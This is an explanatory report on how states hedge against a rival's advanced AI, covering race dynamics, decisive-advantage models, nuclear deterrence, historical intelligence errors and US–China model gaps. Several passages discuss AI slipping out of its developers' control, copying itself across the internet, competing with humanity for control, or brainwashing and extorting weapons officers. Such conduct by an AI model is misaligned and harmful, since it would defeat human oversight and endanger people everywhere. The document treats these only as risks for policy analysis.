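# Hedging by states against a rival's advanced AI: when fear justifies it and when it backfires

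## What states fear and what they can do about it

Hedging against a rival's advanced AI means acting now to limit a state's losses if the rival gets it first. "Advanced AI" here means any system that can do most economically and militarily important mental work. No government knows when or whether a rival will have such a system, but several are already hedging. They are securing chips, hardening networks, funding domestic models and restricting exports, while strategists debate sabotage. Some of these measures make a state safer without harming anyone else, but some frighten the rival into doing what the state feared.

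Governments have reason to plan for advanced AI even without a confident forecast. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a research programme at the American think tank RAND, Mitre and Predd treat AI that can replace or exceed human abilities as a technically credible possibility. They argue that a government that dismissed this possibility would have no ideas ready if it proved wrong.

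Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One such system could draft a contract, debug a radar's software and plan a supply route about as well as professionals in those fields. Definitions differ, however. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also requires that the system can improve itself, because enthusiasts' hopes of explosive growth and transformed armies depend on that ability. The difference matters to a defence ministry because an AI that matches a well-educated adult but can't improve itself might leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

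Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for instance, take a week to design a weapon that human engineers could never have designed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI systems did the research to build better AI systems, which would then do that research even better. This loop is called an intelligence explosion.

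AI runs on compute, which means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Many hedges concern compute because it is the part of AI that a state can most easily count, store, embargo or bomb.

### Three forms of the fear

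The most dramatic fear is military defeat by weapons that AI makes possible. Mueller's chapter says AGI's advocates expect it to give its owner military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, growth fast enough to shift the world's distribution of power, and tools to manipulate an adversary's politics. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave US senators a more concrete example: a company announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Whoever controls that model could search for flaws in every foreign power grid and command network at once.

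Beijing has a more political version of this fear. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 about AI's growing ability to find and exploit software flaws. But his chief concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide Chinese society.

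At the extreme, a lead in AI would become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. Analysts disagree about whether any lead could be that large. The idea is so alarming because the result might be permanent. A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can usually hope to rearm, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a winner that uses its advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force, after which nobody can catch up.

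A quieter fear is economic subordination, which can come from a friendly supplier as well as a rival. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could keep their formal sovereignty but lose practical control over the systems that run their industry, health care and defence. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive required Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A Japanese or German company that had built its work around the models lost access to them, even though its government was a US ally.

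Such dependence might last because of the gap in spending. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The European Union's programme for very large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

The remaining fear is that a rival will lose control of its own AI. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable system will pursue the goals they intend, and an accident would affect other countries too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet, and that it could do harm without being hostile if pursuing its goals used up things people depend on. Chinese officials have also written about this danger. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* quotes a 2025 framework in which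 China's cyberspace regulator foresees sudden leaps in intelligence and AI "competing with humanity for control".

This last fear conflicts with the other two, because a government afraid of defeat or subordination has a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time for safety work on both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice as a game between states that depends mainly on how bad each thinks losing control would be. Under some conditions, racing is the best strategy for each state, even though both know it could end in catastrophe. If a state thinks losing control would be bad enough, a moratorium on superintelligence can serve its own interest. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could therefore reasonably choose opposite precautions because they rank the dangers differently.

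### The main actors in late 2026

The United States has the strongest models, and its president, Donald Trump, has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China is close behind. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* collects estimates that put China's openly available models three to seven months behind the American leaders, and it reports that the US intelligence community believes Beijing aims to take first place by 2030. In both countries the models are built by companies with their own interests, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China while some of them sought government contracts and lighter regulation. The middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and Canada, have real economic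 or military weight but cannot build leading models alone. They have begun to act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint call by 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, for measures to control the most capable models.

### Hedges, buffers and latency

A hedge is a step a state takes now to limit its losses if something it fears happens. For example, a state might keep a freely downloadable AI model ready in case a foreign supplier cuts off access to a better one. This takes resources even if the cut-off never comes. Diplomats also use the word more narrowly, to mean staying on good terms with two great powers to avoid depending on either. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) uses it in that sense.

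A buffer is a hedge that uses stocks, spare capacity, defences or lead time to give a state time to respond. A warehouse holding a year's supply of AI chips is a buffer, and so is a hospital that can work for a month with its computers down.

Latency is the ability to build a capability quickly without having built it yet. Japan, which has reactors, plutonium and space rockets but no bomb, is the standard nuclear example. In AI, a country with its own data centres, electricity and experienced engineers could start a large training run far sooner than one that had to build the data centres first. Canada is moving this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how it gave up on comprehensive AI legislation in favour of targeted laws and "sovereign capacity", meaning AI resources under its own control.

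The most extreme option is preventive action, which means acting now to stop a rival becoming stronger later, such as by bombing a data centre because its models may be dangerous in three years. Pre-emptive action instead responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent, such as by destroying missiles as the enemy prepares to launch them. Nearly every proposal to attack AI projects is preventive, because the danger is still some way off.

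### Why one state's precaution can alarm another

Strategists took most of their terms for this subject from the nuclear age. One is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose a country builds a large data centre to find and fix security flaws in its own networks. The same machines and model can find flaws in its neighbour's networks. The neighbour cannot verify the first country's intentions, so it builds a data centre too. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, though both wanted only protection. AI is an especially bad case because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it as they would planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

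Strategic stability means that no state gains by striking first or by starting a new round of arming. Between nuclear powers, it depends heavily on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other no matter who fires first, so neither gains by rushing to attack. This condition is called mutual assured destruction.

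Some strategists worry that AI will restore the reward for attacking, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks neither is likely, since a defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even if Fearon is right, fear could still lead to an attack because, as Mueller points out, decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to strike as one that thinks so correctly.

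A state might therefore reassure its rival without giving up the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two promises. The more demanding is that the state's AI work will not significantly change the balance of power. A more modest promise is that, even if the balance does shift, this work will not threaten others' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. China or the United States might accept the modest promise, but it would offer less to a country that has no deterrent and worries mainly about its economy.

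### From stockpiles to sabotage

The table arranges the possible responses by how much they usually threaten the rival, starting with the least.

| Response | Example | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | A reserve of AI chips in case of an embargo | Almost none, unless the reserve could train a leading model |
| Defences | Patched networks, dispersed data centres, vaccine factories | Usually small; a shield against nuclear retaliation is the great exception |
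| Latent capacity | Domestic data centres, power and engineers | Uncertainty about when the state might make a dash for advanced AI |
| Staying ahead and denial | Faster model development, bans on chip exports | A wider gap and a slower route to closing it |
| Sabotage or attack | A cyberattack on a training run, a missile strike on a data centre | Direct loss, with a risk of war |

People call every measure in this table a hedge or a precaution, but the measures work in different ways. A chip reserve reduces the state's own loss whatever the rival does, so the state can wait before acting on an alarming intelligence report. An export ban protects the state only as far as it weakens the rival, and the rival will respond. Mint reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has condemned "placing one country's security over that of others", a veiled reference to the American ban on exports of the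 most advanced chips, and has pushed for a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry.

Unlike buying fire insurance, hedging against a rival's advanced AI can help cause the event it is meant to protect against. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. An American sprint meant as insurance against a Chinese sprint could therefore provoke one.

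States can't safely judge how threatening a measure is by its label. Mueller finds that most ways of protecting AI facilities give a state little offensive power, and that resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone. But the strategy he calls "protect and preempt" also allows striking an adversary's weapons before the adversary can use them, so "protection" could mean either spare generators or an air raid.

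### What "justified" can mean

Calling a hedge justified can mean that it is prudent for the state that adopts it, that it is good for stability among states generally, or that it is lawful or morally permissible. These judgements differ more often than politicians suggest in speeches.

A government convinced that it was about to lose its independence for good might judge a preventive strike on a rival's data centres prudent, even knowing that it could start a war between nuclear powers. The strike would probably be illegal, since, as Mueller notes, pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. An opposite proposal is that a state should deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rival. That might well be stabilising, and no obvious law forbids it, but whether it was prudent would depend on the rival's restraint.

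Racing is the hardest case. A state breaks no general rule of international law by building better AI than its neighbours, and its leaders may sincerely believe that coming second would be ruinous. But if the race raises the chance that someone loses control of a superintelligent system, those leaders are risking the lives of people in every other country, few of whom had any say in the decision.

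## Estimating what a rival's lead in AI would be worth

Whether coming second would be ruinous depends on what the winner could do with its lead. Some serious people think six months' lead in AI would be worth about as much as six months' lead in mobile phones, in which case few of the more drastic hedges would make sense and bombing a data centre would be absurd. Others think the same lead would let a rival dictate terms permanently, and almost any hedge would then seem worthwhile.

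### How a few months could become decisive

Those who think a lead in AI would be decisive argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress will no longer depend on how many good researchers a developer can hire. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they expect even shortages of chips and energy to ease, because AI could design better chips and speed up their production.

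Automating research would make a small lead grow. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If research moves at its usual pace, the rival is behind by six months of ordinary progress, which is a minor disadvantage. If automated research runs ten times as fast, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in the six months before the rival automates its own research. The rival can follow the same path six months later, so the leader must either keep accelerating or use its advantage before the rival catches up.

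The leader could use its advantage in AI to develop weapons. Proponents expect superhuman hacking, tightly coordinated drone swarms, new biological weapons and missile defences that work. With enough of these, the leader could disarm its rival quickly, including its nuclear forces, with little harm to itself, and then forbid anyone else to build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" compares the military advantage from superintelligence with that from nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner hopes that once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer to leave China's affairs alone and share the benefits of AI if China accepted limits on its own AI, though China might see that offer as an ultimatum.

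The claim about nuclear forces matters most against a nuclear-armed rival, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its orders, however far behind it is in everything else. A country without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally has less protection, so it might find the speed-up in research frightening enough on its own. Proponents also assume that the leader keeps control of its own AI throughout.

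### Whether AI can take over AI research

Experts have quickly brought forward their forecasts of when AI will match people. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. AI that matched skilled people at nearly everything could also do AI research, and AI coding agents already play a crucial part in its engineering.

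It is less clear how much faster research would then go. More than half of the experts in the survey gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses a more modest estimate by Eth and Davidson, in which automating AI research speeds up progress in AI software three to six times. That progress has recently been worth about as much as doubling the available computing power every six months, so the speedup would make it worth a doubling every month or two. Both speedup figures are projections.

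The speed-up would also depend on how much of the work people still had to do, such as deciding which ideas were worth trying. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast.

Even without a runaway loop, a fivefold speedup would make a six-month lead worth two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Automated research within a decade is likely enough to plan for, but the runaway loop that might follow is much less certain.

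### Whether the lead would last

Rivals copy the leader's AI, which can shorten its lead. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite strict export controls. Other estimates are somewhat longer. One method of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese developers doing this to American models without permission, to make up for their shortage of computing power. Spies can also steal a model, and some analysts that Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

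In late 2026, Chinese developers were still only months behind the leading companies, although Anthropic had once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

However, that record comes from a period when people did most of the research and companies sold access to nearly everything they built. If a developer kept its strongest model for internal research, outsiders could not distil it. They could still steal it, but if the leader's AI improved ten times faster than AI does today, a stolen model might be badly out of date within two months. The thief would also need enough chips to run it. So imitation is a good reason to doubt that today's leads are worth much, but a weaker reason to dismiss a lead held when research speeds up.

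### From better AI to usable power

Even a lasting lead in AI is only a lead in AI until a state does something with it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026, sets out five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over what people around the world read and believe;
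- new military capabilities;
- large-scale loss of control over AI;
- wider political effects that follow from the others.

The first country to reach AGI could end up weaker than before if it lost control of the technology. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes also argues that AGI wouldn't bring supremacy by itself, because its owner would still have to convert it into growth, political influence and military strength.

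Turning a lead in AI into military power could be slow. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would then have to make thousands of decisions about training, command and supply, while people who disagreed about those decisions defended their own interests. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if a state had integrated it into its military capabilities.

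A slower effect can still be large. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. On this view, the country that uses AI most widely would gain the most. The Cipher Brief's article suggests this could well be China, which accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

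AI also advances unevenly. Fearon notes that it does best on narrow, well-defined problems such as chess or predicting how proteins fold, and he expects it to struggle with problems that require getting many people to change what they do. Countries also focus on different kinds of AI. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes finds that China does not currently pursue AGI as a formally defined national goal, although its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. China is investing heavily in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers consider an alternative route to general intelligence. A lead in chatbots might therefore be weak evidence of a lead in automated factories.

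These objections mostly don't apply to cyber power. Finding a flaw in software is a narrow problem with a clear test of success, and an attacker doesn't need a factory to exploit it. A state that doubts the rest of the argument should still expect to see the effects of a rival's lead first in its own networks.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon mainly disputes the claim that AI could neutralise nuclear forces. He argues that the leading state could escape retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried caches at about the same time, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended. Even if an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying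 them all would be about 13%. Because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy, Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds.

Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the leader from nuclear attack, because a rival could deliver a bomb by other means. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory along drug traffickers' routes, or hide weapons in the oceans. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can make such an attack harder by disconnecting its nuclear systems more thoroughly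 from outside networks.

If the weaker side keeps even a few nuclear weapons it can deliver, it can resist on the matters it cares about most. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if its own existence is at stake and the rich country only wants a concession.

Fearon's case is strong if the leader is a few years ahead, but weaker if there is a very fast intelligence explosion, because countermeasures take time. A government could not develop a new kind of submarine within a few months of learning of the danger, for example, and Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the officers who control the weapons, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be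 among anyone's five worst problems in that case. Some of his countermeasures are alarming in themselves. If states hid bombs in each other's cities, deterrence might survive, but accidents and thefts would become far more likely.

His conclusion also applies only to nuclear-armed states, so a country without a nuclear deterrent can't rely on it for reassurance. It doesn't rule out a state with a lead in AI growing rich enough to dominate others without fighting them.

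### Decisive economic advantage

Sytsma studied that last possibility for RAND with a mathematical model of two competing blocs. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead in which the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot restore the balance in time.

Better AI is worth using in more of the economy. Wider use yields data and experience that improve the AI, and extra income that pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still wider use. This feedback widens the lead, while the follower narrows it by copying the technology, adopting it and building its own data centres. Whether the lead grows depends on which effect is stronger.

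In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment is quick, Sytsma gives an exact condition for the leader's advantage to grow. Let β be how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ how strongly better technology widens use. The leader pulls away if β × ρ is greater than the product of the yearly rates at which its leads in technology and in use fade. If both leads fade at 0.2 a year, that product is 0.04. The gap then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, since β × ρ is 0.09, but closes if both are 0.1, since β × ρ is only 0.01.

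A lead can widen in two other ways. In an intelligence explosion, a technology lead speeds up its own growth, so the gap widens even if the leader learns nothing from wider use. When chips are scarce, a leader can pull away by using its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing the strengths of these effects at random from wide ranges. The leader started between three months and two years ahead. The table gives the share of runs in which the catch-up effects outweighed the opposing effects, and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

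| Head start | Catch-up won: fast investment | Catch-up won: slow investment | 100-fold gap: fast investment | 100-fold gap: slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made extreme gaps more common. To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

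Nearly all the extreme results depend on an intelligence explosion, which occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the other runs, and learning from wider use accounted for two.

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the technology lead's effect on its own growth uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws gave the leader a self-reinforcing lead from the start. He based the 0.50 upper limit partly on an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would survive imitation by the follower. Assuming faster copying would lower that limit and produce fewer runaway leads. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, assumes that AI stays under control, and leaves out alliances. It is useful for identifying what to watch: how fast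 the leader's AI improves itself, how fast others copy it, and how much of the income goes back into hardware.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength campaign to restrict the leader's technology, chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later. But a state that acts early does so before it knows whether an explosion is under way, and the argument for acting early can also make a preventive war look attractive.

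A vast gap in income does not by itself let the richer state conquer the poorer one, and Sytsma does not claim that it does. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's. Yet, as Fearon points out, the United States has been unable to invade North Korea or even make Kim Jong Un's government give up its nuclear weapons. But wealth on that scale could buy influence over everyone else, including the suppliers and allies on whom the poorer state depends.

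### What people do when they believe in a decisive lead

Officials will have to act before anyone settles these arguments. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president during an imagined crisis. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion. Participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company wanted direct government support because it believed it had crossed the threshold of AGI. Staff presented possible responses, and the participants recommended one.

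All participants faced the same crisis, but those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

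The participants may have accepted the premise because they already favoured the tough measures it justified, and an exercise like this can't show whether they did. Either way, their recommendations rested on technical claims that they knew they could not check during the crisis. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI was a lasting advantage.

Other RAND work models the race as driven by states' beliefs. Each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage it expects from being first against the dangers it perceives, such as uncontrolled AI or war. In this model, the incentive to accelerate persists until states can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks.

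A government that overestimates the value of a lead in AI could start a race, just as a false belief that a deterrent is failing could start a war. A government therefore has to estimate both what a lead would be worth and what its rival thinks a lead would be worth. An American official who finds Fearon convincing still has to plan for the possibility that a counterpart in Beijing finds Aschenbrenner convincing.

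## Finding out what the rival is really doing

An official deciding whether to hedge starts by estimating what the rival has, what it is building and what it wants. Governments have made several such estimates badly since 1939, and some of the measures they took lasted longer than the fears that prompted them.

### Four overestimates and a surprise

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and it soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in Norway. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany was already well ahead of the Allies in developing an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to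 affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Heisenberg and his colleagues kept working on a reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction. The United States set up the Manhattan Project to build its own bomb a few months after the German army's decision.

In November 1944, Allied investigators read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and discovered that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it eventually cost about $2 billion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, whose nuclear research had never been the reason for building them.

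After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was about to overtake them in intercontinental missiles, a fear known as the missile gap. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. In 1961 it actually had about four launchers ready for use. The analysts had based their estimate on what Soviet factories could make, with little evidence of what they were making. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting about his production lines. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because of evidence from spy flights, which he would not reveal.

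Satellite photographs settled the question, and by September 1961 the official American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. But John F. Kennedy had already campaigned on the missile gap, won the presidency and sped up American missile programmes, and he did not reverse the expansion. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles on land. Historians count the American lead among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, so the mistaken belief in a Soviet advantage may have helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis.

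The Soviet biological weapons programme shows a state arming against a programme that its rival had closed. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Soviet officials widely assumed that the Americans were cheating. Moscow secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, partly because of this suspicion and partly because generals wanted the weapons and institutes wanted the work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI made the suspicion worse by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, wrote that he believed in the American one until December 1991, when he toured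 American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of it. Western governments made the opposite mistake, failing to grasp the scale of the Soviet programme until one of its scientists defected in 1989.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had destroyed its stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The agencies relied partly on an Iraqi defector who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. They also remembered that they had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its programmes well. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still be armed. United Nations inspectors found no stockpiles in the months before the invasion of March 2003, but the US government did not wait for them to finish.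 The government's own investigators confirmed the error in 2004. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American soldiers.

Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could have one by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later, but a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The analysts had underrated Soviet industry and did not know how much spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. The surprise helped persuade President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

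These cases are famous because the errors were large, so they can't show how often estimates fail or in which direction. They do show that the same error can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how a state responds. Stockpiling chips against a threat that never appears wastes some money, but an invasion can't be undone. Good evidence may also come too late or change little, because by then a government has budgets, factories and promises to voters that depend on the old estimate.

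### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In principle, AI should be easier to assess than a secret weapon, because anyone can test a released model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match earlier American scores. NIST, the American technology standards agency, has run its own evaluations, and Inc. Russia reports one of them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the two countries' best models across dozens of tests. Other analysts, including Bloomberg Intelligence, compare scores directly. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's findings.

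| Measure | Period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | From 2023 to about the start of 2026 | Seven months on average; between four and 14 |
| NIST's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Inc. Russia | April 2026 | About eight months |
| Dozens of tests, in 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Six and a half months |
| Scores on the LiveBench test, in The Business Times | October 2026 | 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year |

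The measures in months agree fairly well with each other, but the 3% gap makes the models look nearly equal. Both can be right, because when the leading models all score above 80 on a test, as they do on LiveBench, half a year of progress may add only two or three points. The two kinds of measure also differed in April, when Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap, taken from Stanford University's annual AI Index, while NIST was finding a lag of eight months. A government that wants to know how long it has before a rival catches up needs the figure in months.

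scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this figure also depends on the method. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind the weaker American model and three months behind the stronger one. If we assume that American scores rose steadily between January and May, it is five months behind. Because scores actually jump when developers release new models, an analyst can honestly report any of these numbers.

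Many AI companies, American ones included, also buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they lag, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Interconnects considers the published scores of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be genuine but thinks the model is probably narrower than its best American competitors. A high score may therefore overstate how useful a model would be to an army or a ministry.

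Rankings change within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another index. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) cited a gap of six to seven months and thought it could widen to nine. A fair estimate of China's general lag in late 2026 is six to eight months, somewhat longer than the lowest figures American commentators quote.

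The lag may be larger in cyberattack, the ability that frightens governments most. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes one of the tests, which gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to develop a complete working attack. A month later, however, Z.ai announced that it had matched Mythos, the Anthropic system that finds security flaws automatically. A company's announcement is weaker evidence than a government test, but this test doesn't refute Z.ai's claim because it was of a different company's model.

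### What outsiders can and cannot see

None of these measures covers models that developers keep to themselves, which are what a state afraid of a sudden breakthrough mainly worries about. The state has to infer their existence from other signs.

The physical signs are the easiest to find. Leading developers train their models in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily hide them underground. Analysts can photograph the buildings, estimate the power supply and count the chips that companies buy or make. For example, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips that year. But such counts are approximate, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent computing power abroad.

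Even an accurate count of a rival's data centres may mislead a state about how capable the rival's AI is. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind. China makes up much of the difference with things satellites can't photograph, such as better algorithms and training on the answers of American models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that it claimed cost just $6 million to train. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the achievement surprised them, and even a complete list of China's data centres might not have alerted American analysts to it.

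In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) uses the R1 case to argue against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Arnold argues that states could make two disastrous mistakes under MAIM. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack to stop an attempt to build superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new Chinese model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead.

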